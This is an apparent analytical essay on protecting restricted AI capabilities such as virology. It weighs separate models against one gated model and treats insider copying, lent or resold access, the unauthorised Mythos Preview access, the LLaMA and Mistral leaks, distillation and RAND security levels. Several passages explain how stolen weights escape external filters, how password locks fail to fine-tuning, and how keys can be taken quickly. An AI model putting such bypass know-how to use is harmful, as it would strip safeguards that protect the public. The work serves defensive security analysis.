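- Copying the weights. Anyone who can read the model's files can take them to another computer, where the developer's filters and account checks no longer apply.
- Changing who is authorised. Anyone who administers permissions can add an account to the virology tier, or switch off a filter for everybody.
- Lending access. Anyone with a valid account can send requests for a friend, an employer or a paying stranger, or simply share the login.

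Copying does the most lasting damage because the developer can't recall a copied file. It can reverse a change in permissions or close an account that someone has lent out, and until then every request still passes through its servers. But many more people can usually lend access than copy the file, because every vetted user at every customer can do it.

The table shows who is likely to hold each power over a restricted capability such as virology. Companies divide the work differently, so anyone assessing a particular developer should ask it for its own list.

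| Arrangement | Who can copy the restricted weights | Who can change authorisation | Who can lend access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hosted models | Researchers and operations staff for the virology model | Staff who manage that model's accounts | Vetted customers, and employees or contractors with test accounts |
| One hosted model behind filters, such as Fable and Mythos | Researchers and operations staff for the whole product | Staff who manage accounts or maintain the filters | The same groups |
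| Either arrangement on a cloud partner's servers | The developer's staff, plus partner staff who administer the machines | The developer's staff, plus partner staff if they manage accounts | The same groups, plus partner staff with accounts |
| Complete locked model installed at vetted laboratories | The developer's staff, plus each laboratory's computer administrators | Whoever controls the key or switch at each laboratory | Each laboratory's users |
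| Open-weight model with the capability locked | Anyone | Anyone who has the key or removes the lock | Anyone who can unlock a copy |
| Open-weight model with the capability removed | Only people with access to the complete master copy | Staff who control access to the master copy | People authorised to use the master copy |

With hosted models, the choice between one model and several mainly changes who can copy the restricted weights. The same vetted customers need the virology capability either way, and any of them can share their access with others.

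### The group that reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to Project Glasswing partners, on April 7, 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg based this on documentation and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

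The group seems to have had help from an insider. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, quotes the Financial Review as saying that AI companies commonly hire contractors to test models, though it was unclear which vendor was involved.

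Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. A spokesperson said in a statement that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the activity had affected its core systems or spread beyond the vendor's environment. It does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

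The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cybersecurity, and it said its motive was curiosity. Anthropic was fortunate, because someone with worse intentions could have used the same access to attack computer systems.

Anthropic already kept Mythos Preview separate from its public models, but this did not stop the group, because the contractor's environment was one of the places where the model was meant to be available. A developer with a separate virology model would have the same weakness if it gave a contractor access for testing.

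Hosting the model limited the damage. None of the reports suggests that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still end the group's access. But a developer has to notice such access before ending it, and the group had already been using Mythos for two weeks when Bloomberg published its report.

### How quickly the risk adds up

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organisations. In an interview for *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said that thousands of people at these companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable.

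Lindner's figure is an outsider's estimate, but a simple calculation supports the reasoning. If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *p* of misusing their access in a year, then:

chance that at least one person misuses it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each person who can unlock the model has a one in a thousand chance of misusing it. With 50 people, the chance of at least one misuse is about 5%. With 2,000 people it is about 86%, even though nearly all of them are honest. Halving the group to 1,000 only lowers the risk to about 63%, so a developer with a very large group has to shrink it drastically to make misuse unlikely.

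The numbers are invented, and real people do not all pose the same risk. Staff at a bank with strict security may be much less likely to share a login than a contractor who spends a lot of time on a forum about unreleased models. Counting people is still a useful start because a developer can count its authorised users far more easily than it can judge their honesty.

Lindner also concluded that China must already have access to Mythos if a random online forum did. That is speculation, because one group's success shows that the controls had a gap, not whether anyone else found it.

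### Weights leaked by the people who received them

Two earlier leaks did more lasting damage because the recipients had the weights. In February 2023, Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers, saying it would approve them case by case. Those researchers could download and fine-tune the weights. In early March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and CyberScoop reported that copies spread quickly across file-sharing networks.

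Two US senators later wrote to Meta about the leak. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they said that the company's vetting appeared to have been minimal and that the full model was online within days, available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but every approved researcher could still have copied the file.

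The French company Mistral lost control of a model through an even smaller group. On about January 28, 2024, a user posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Its origin was unknown for a few days, until Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral had trained the model in a hurry so the company could start working with a few selected customers.

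The leaked copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace it, though Mensch did not say so. The watermark did not prevent the leak or stop people from using the file. The copy was also quantised, meaning someone had shortened its numbers so that the model could run on less powerful computers. Within days, another user released an unquantised version for download.

Mensch called the leaked Mistral model an old one that the company had distributed "quite openly". Instead of demanding its removal, he suggested that the person who posted it consider giving credit. A developer could hardly respond that way if the file contained advanced virology. If a locked model were given to five laboratories, one careless employee could leak it in the same way.

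If laboratories need their own copies, the developer can at least leave out capabilities they did not ask for, such as a locked cybersecurity module.

### The Google engineer who copied trade secrets

An employee can also copy valuable files for personal gain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence against Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of technical documents from Google's network to a personal cloud account. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began to found another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

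The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. The case shows that an insider at a leading AI company could keep taking confidential material for months. It is not a known case of weight theft, since the Department of Justice does not mention model weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft convictions.

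Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to him.

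The threat of prosecution probably deters many employees, but a developer should not depend on it. Ding told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Someone who expects to build a company on stolen files may accept the risk of a fairly short prison sentence.

A 200 GB file of model weights is much larger than two thousand pages of Google's documents, so an alert system is more likely to detect it leaving the network. But a thief needs to take the file only once, and a working model is useful to people who could never build a supercomputer from those documents.

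### What is known about resold access

Some insiders might rent out their access. A reseller forwards strangers' requests through an account it controls, so the developer sees one customer when hundreds of people may be using the model. The developer then learns nothing about those people by vetting the account holder.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, gave the best public evidence of illegal resale. It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes three NCSC officials, who wrote that attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which other software sends requests to a hosted model.

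The officials did not say which models the resellers offered, or whether any of those models were restricted to vetted customers. A reseller could be passing on ordinary commercial access to people who have been banned by the developer or want to hide their identity. The warning is good evidence that attackers buy resold access, but not that they can buy access to Mythos.

The attacks the NCSC described did not seem to require a restricted model either. They exploited known weaknesses, and the agency said the tools did not let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't do without them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said older open models with weak safeguards worked well enough for many groups.

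Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground marketplaces were selling jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services, but forum claims about Mythos resellers remain unconfirmed. A seller could easily pass off a cheaper model as Mythos, and many buyers would have trouble telling the difference.

Resale of access could still become a serious problem for restricted models. Buyers would pay more for access that ordinary people cannot get, so a vetted customer's employee has more to gain by selling it.

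### Which control limits which power

A developer can reduce copying by letting fewer people read the weights. Many employees who work on a model only need to send it requests, which they can do through an internal service that doesn't give them access to the weight files. A smaller group can then handle those files when they train the model or install it on servers. This does little to prevent lending, since everyone with an account can still pass on the model's answers.

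Keeping keys apart from weights also limits copying. If one team stores the encrypted virology module and another holds the key, an employee who steals only the file cannot use it. But an administrator of the server that runs the module may be able to save a decrypted copy, as could happen with an encrypted module sent to a laboratory. Special hardware can make this harder but adds some cost.

How much a separate key helps also depends on the kind of lock. It works well for an encrypted module or for weights left out of the file, but much less well for a password-locked model, which fine-tuning can often unlock. It doesn't protect against misuse by a vetted user who already has access through an account.

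A developer can stop any one person from changing who is authorised by requiring a second employee to approve each change before it takes effect. Suppose 20 people can change permissions, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to abuse that power in a given year. If any of them can act alone, the chance of abuse that year is about 2%. If two dishonest people have to cooperate, it falls to about 0.02%.

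In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it, and an intruder may gain control of two accounts. The approver should therefore be someone with a good reason to look closely, such as the person responsible for the vetting programme. The rule should also cover changes to the filters, since switching off the virology filter would authorise everyone at once.

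Two-person approval also helps protect the weights if the developer requires it before anyone exports them. It is impractical for ordinary requests to the model, so it cannot prevent people from lending their access.

Logs are the main control on lending. Reviewers can use them to spot a researcher's account that is active around the clock or sends requests far from that person's work, as well as unexplained permission changes and large file transfers. Logs only help if someone reviews them in time and the people they cover can't edit them. Ding's uploads continued for about eleven months, which is far too long when a thief could copy a model in a day.

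Some customers object to logging, as they did to Anthropic's rule on keeping data. A developer could record who used the model and how much without keeping every message, but subtle misuse would then be harder to detect.

Giving each person in a laboratory their own login makes it easier to tell who sent a request and lets the developer close one login without cutting off everyone else. The developer can also limit what each account can do by offering a narrower product such as Claude Security, whose customers can't write the prompts. A borrowed account is then less useful to an attacker.

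### When one model gives more people access

Running a public coding assistant takes many people. Engineers install it on thousands of servers, make it faster and fix it when it fails, and cloud partners may do some of this work in their own data centres.

Suppose 400 people can read the assistant's weights, while only 20 need access to the weights of a separate virology model for five laboratories. If the virology capability is locked inside the assistant, all 400 could take it, rather than just those 20. At the earlier figure of one in a thousand per person per year, using separate models lowers the chance that someone misuses this access in a year from about 33% to 2%.

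The developer gets this benefit only if it separates the staff as well as the files. If the same 400 engineers administer the servers for both models, all of them can still copy the virology model. A shared backup system or a common administrator password would have much the same effect.

An engineer who accidentally turns off a filter also exposes less if the public model never learned virology. But an engineer could still send ordinary users to the wrong model, so the developer has to protect the account system in both arrangements.

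### When separate models do

Each additional model means more files to protect, because developers keep older versions, backups and test copies. Four models with three versions each make 12 sets of weights, or 24 with a backup of each. A single model with three versions and their backups makes six. A forgotten test copy is as useful to a thief as the one on the main server, so someone has to know where every copy is and who can read it.

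Separate models can also require more people. Ten restricted models with 20 staff each would leave up to 200 people able to copy a dangerous capability. Each could take only one, which still limits the damage from a single dishonest employee. But the developer has more teams to supervise and may need contractors to test every model. The contractors' environments need protection too, as the Mythos Preview incident showed.

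The worst option is to ship separate models that share the restricted capability, as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber largely do. Guarding the Cyber version with a small team does not reduce the number of people who can copy the underlying ability, and the developer must protect a second set of weights.

GRAM and LoRA adapters could keep both numbers fairly low. The developer would run one base model for everyone and keep the virology module on a few servers with a small staff. The researchers who trained the complete model would still have had access to everything. If the developer also loaded the module onto every public server, to switch on for vetted laboratories' requests, the administrators of those servers could copy it too.

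## Working out what a thief would get

An administrator who copies a model's weights and a hacker who breaks in and steals them end up with the same file. What they can do with it depends on which capabilities the weights contain and whether any lock on them is also built into the weights.

Running a stolen model is fairly cheap. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research institute RAND named only two things a thief would still need after stealing the weights. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights.

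### Why an external gate stays behind

Fable's classifiers are separate from the model, which can process any input without them. A thief who loads the weights into other software can get answers without going through the classifiers. Even if the thief stole the classifiers too, they could choose not to run them.

A stolen copy of Fable would therefore be a stolen copy of Mythos. The only safeguard left would be the model's training to decline dangerous requests, which fine-tuning can undo cheaply.

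A lock that works inside the network can also fail once the model is stolen. A method by Rauba and colleagues makes one model more or less capable by changing how much of the detail in its weights the server uses. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced Tiered Language Models, points out that this method assumes the developer controls how the model runs, so it offers no protection once somebody else has the file.

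Encryption can protect a stored file, but not the decrypted weights on a server running the model. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap with hardware that keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. The experts RAND interviewed strongly supported it, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. The comparisons below assume the thief has a usable copy.

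### What each kind of copy contains

| Stolen copy | Is the virology ability in the file? | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on filtered data | No | Suitable texts, expertise and computing power to teach it |
| GRAM copy with the virology module deleted | Mostly not | About the same |
| Complete GRAM model with the module switched off | Yes | Nothing; whoever runs the file controls the switch |
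| Hosted model without its filters | Yes | At most, some fine-tuning to undo refusals |
| Password-locked model | Yes | The password, or fine-tuning |
| Tiered Language Model without its key | Yes, in an arrangement that hides it | The key, or a way to defeat the lock |
| Tiered Language Model with its key | Yes | Nothing |

Deleting the GRAM module removes most of the restricted capability, but not all of it, because the core learns a little from the restricted text. In the published experiments, the remaining model differed only slightly from a filtered model.

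A password-locked model may offer even less protection than the table suggests. SudoLM's password is text in the system prompt, so the software that serves vetted customers has to store it somewhere. An intruder who can copy the weights from the server running that software may well be able to read the password too.

Tiered Language Models do better, since the published attacks without the key recovered none of the private facts. But a thief can keep trying for years, using new methods as researchers publish them, and the developer cannot change the lock on a stolen copy. A thief also needs no key if the copy comes from a server running the keyed model, because applying the key has already moved the weights into their keyed arrangement.

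The key's small size makes it easier to steal. One common defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the network. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, copying a 200 GB model would take about 23 days, during which someone might notice. Copying the 266 KiB key that El Feghali and colleagues estimate for a model of that size would take less than three seconds.

### RAND's five security levels

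The likelihood of a theft depends on who attempts it. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. For each class, it described a set of protections that would probably stop attackers in that class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|
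| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive activity |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
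| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Insiders first appear at SL3. RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached only SL2.

RAND calls the levels a rough tool, and its experts disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some experts insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical.

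In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought the missing protections for models connected to the internet might take about five years to develop and install. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for SL5 facilities that it says developers could build now with proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended.

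Such a facility would have limited connections to the outside, software that rarely changes and tight restrictions on who may enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A public coding assistant would be very hard to run this way, but a virology model for five laboratories might be manageable. That favours separate models, because a developer that puts the virology in the coding assistant can protect the combined model only as strictly as a mass-market service allows.

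### What developers and reviewers say in 2026

Anthropic measures itself against its own standard, ASL-3, which it adopted in May 2025. It designed the standard's security requirements to protect model weights from attackers who do not work for a state.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It does not commit to the higher standard alone because, it argues, careful developers could fall behind while those with the weakest protections set the pace. That may be right about competition, but the company's firm commitments are still weaker than what it recommends for the most dangerous models.

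*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, says Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no leading AI developer can currently stop such insiders or states.

The report lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights, physical security keys and limits on outgoing data. It redacts caveats about six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

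Outside reviewers seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a December 4 Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below SL3. The ratings come from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, so they are less reliable than a published audit, but Anthropic's rating fits its own account of which attackers it can stop.

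*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an outside critique, argues that a promise to resist corporate espionage has to cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies are also cloud providers, and their employees may have physical access to the machines that run the model. Whether or not Anthropic has broken its promise, a developer that considers only its own buildings and employees will underestimate the risk of theft.

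A stronger external gate may also give a determined attacker more reason to steal the weights, and the stolen copy won't have the gate. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation to make it harder to get unrestricted use of a model in other ways, which makes theft more attractive by comparison.

### A worked example with invented numbers

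Suppose that each site that stores a model has a 1% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others. These figures are invented, since nobody has published real ones. With *n* sites:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

A developer that serves everyone from one model with virology capabilities might keep it at 50 sites. The chance that a thief steals it from at least one of them is 39.5%. If the developer instead keeps the virology model at 3 sites and a weaker public model at 50, the chance that a thief gets the virology model is 3.0%. The chance that a thief gets the public model is still 39.5%, but that model is only a coding assistant.

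An external gate does not reduce the 39.5% chance, because the thief takes the weights without the gate. A lock inside the weights could reduce it. Every copy has the same lock, so a method that opens one copy opens all of them. If there is a 50% chance that someone finds such a method, the thief has a 19.7% chance of getting a usable virology capability.

To do as well as separate models, the lock would have to fail much less often:

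2.97% ÷ 39.5% ≈ 7.5%

| Arrangement | Sites with the virology ability | Chance that the lock fails | Chance that a thief gets the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model behind an external gate | 50 | The gate stays behind | 39.5% |
| One model with a lock in the weights | 50 | 50% | 19.7% |
| One model with a lock in the weights | 50 | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Separate models | 3 | No lock | 3.0% |

The developer would therefore need to be more than 92% sure that the lock will hold for as long as the ability stays dangerous, because someone who steals a locked file this year can open it three years from now. No published lock has been tested on a large model by determined attackers over several years, so I don't see how a developer could justify that much confidence yet.

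Assuming that the sites are independent favours separate models. If all the sites share an administrator password or a software flaw, one break-in could open them all. In the extreme case, where the sites are always robbed together, the chance is 1% whether there are 3 sites or 50.

Thieves also choose their targets. Someone who wants virology will concentrate on the 3 sites that have it, so those sites may face more than a 1% risk. Separate models would do as badly as the single model with the 50% lock if the risk at each of the 3 sites were about 7%. That is possible if the developer guards those sites no better than the rest and a capable state targets them.

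### Adding the theft of keys

The calculation so far assumes that nobody steals the key, which makes the lock look more secure than it is. Vetted laboratories need the virology ability, so somebody has to hold a key.

Suppose first that the developer keeps the key at 3 additional sites that never hold the model, each with the same 1% risk. A thief with the locked file can now use it if the lock fails or if someone steals the key:

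chance of getting the ability = 39.5% × [1 − (1 − *f*) × 0.97]

*f* is the chance that the lock fails. With *f* at 50%, the result rises from 19.7% to 20.3%. The locked model now matches separate models only if *f* is about 4.7%. A perfect lock would lower the result to 1.2%, which is better than with separate models, because the thief would have to succeed twice.

That arrangement is hard to maintain, since any site that runs the model unlocked needs both the model and the key. Suppose instead that 3 of the 50 sites serve the laboratories and hold both. A single theft at any of those 3 gives the thief both, and the chance of this is 3.0%. If the lock also fails half the time, the total risk is 21.2%. Even with a perfect lock, the single model is at best as secure as separate models, and any chance that the lock fails makes it less secure.

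If all 50 sites serve vetted customers, all 50 may need the key. If they do, a thief who steals the model also gets the key, and the risk is back to 39.5%. A developer that wants a lock to protect against theft should therefore not let every server unlock the model on request, even though that is convenient.

### The number of full copies

In this example, most of the advantage of separate models comes from keeping the virology at only 3 sites. If the developer also kept its single model at only 3 sites, the chance of theft would be 3.0% without a lock in the weights. A lock with a 50% chance of failing would reduce that to 1.5%, but it would stay at 3.0% if each site also held the key.

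The single model would then be at least as safe as separate models, and the developer would have one fewer model to guard. But 3 sites may not have enough chips to serve the public. Separate models let the developer run the popular service wherever it needs to and keep the dangerous ability in a few places.

Keeping the virology model at only 3 sites takes discipline. Two forgotten backups would raise the risk from 3.0% to 4.9%, and probably higher, because nobody would be monitoring them. RAND warns that extra copies with weaker security can undo otherwise comprehensive protection. It advises gathering all copies on a few closely monitored systems, and this applies however many models the developer has.

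### Losing an ability without losing the weights

Someone can copy some of a hosted model's capabilities without stealing it, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so limits on outgoing data do not prevent this.

In September 2026, three US agencies accused six AI companies based in China of distilling US models on a large scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the targets were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as an attempt to capture a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

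A distilled copy has none of the original's external gates and might not learn its refusals. Anthropic worries that distilling Fable could spread abilities close to those of the best models, which others could then release without suitable safeguards. The developer cannot repair a distilled copy or a stolen one.

Distillation is less complete than theft because it can copy only what appears in the model's answers. If Fable's filters send virology questions to a weaker model, someone distilling Fable copies the weaker model's virology. If the public model never learned virology, distilling it yields none. In both arrangements, the main concern is a vetted laboratory's account, since it gets the full answers. Separate models help mainly when the public model's filter fails, because that model still can't produce the restricted answers.

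An attacker may need little material. In its risk report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and they make another model substantially better at coding, cyberattacks or biology, according to ai.rud.is. Five researchers who each hold 40 conversations a day would produce that many in 50 days, so a developer that looks only at volume could have trouble telling a busy laboratory from an attacker.

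Anthropic also makes the transcripts less useful for training. It shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens many of the remarks Fable makes between tool uses. To test these defences, Anthropic fine-tuned other models on real transcripts. The defences made the transcripts clearly less useful for teaching coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

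They also have a drawback for honest customers. Mowshowitz accepts the need for them in *Anthropic Risk Report* but notes that users see less of what the model is thinking and doing.

### Where the owner can still repair the lock

A developer that hosts its model can change a filter or close an account within hours, but only once it knows something is wrong. Anthropic's August risk report describes an April incident that seems to be the one Bloomberg reported, in which outsiders reached Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but by then they had had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

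Another fault lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, all traffic from companies that Anthropic paid to rate its models' answers ran without the filters that block dangerous biology. According to ai.rud.is, this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records of what they would have flagged, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months. When Anthropic reviewed the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

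If the same fault had been in a filter shipped to customers, Anthropic would have had to persuade each of them to install the fix. A cloud partner will usually cooperate, though the fix may take longer to reach its servers. A customer with its own disconnected servers can delay or refuse it.

After a public release, the developer has nobody to send a fix to. RAND notes that guarding particular copies also becomes pointless, because anyone can download the model.

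The table assumes that the developer gives partners and customers only the models they need. In every setting, a repair reaches only the copies that the developer or a cooperating partner still controls, not stolen ones.

| Setting | Separate models, or a copy with the module deleted | One model behind an external gate | One model with a lock in the weights | Can the owner still repair the lock? |
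|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The public copy lacks the restricted ability; the laboratories' copy has it | Every ability, without the gate | Every ability, locked unless the thief also gets the key or an unlocked copy | Yes, for everyone who uses the service |
| Cloud partner | The same, but a partner that serves only the public has nothing restricted to lose | Every ability, without the gate | Every ability, with the key likely to be nearby if the partner serves vetted customers | Usually, if the partner installs the repair |
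| Customer's own servers | Only the abilities that this customer received | Every ability, without the gate; the customer could also remove it | Every ability, with the key likely to be nearby if the customer is authorised | Only if the customer installs the repair |
| Public release | Only the public abilities; no theft is necessary | Every ability, without the gate; no theft is necessary | Every ability, behind a lock that anyone can study and attack | No; a new version leaves old copies unchanged |
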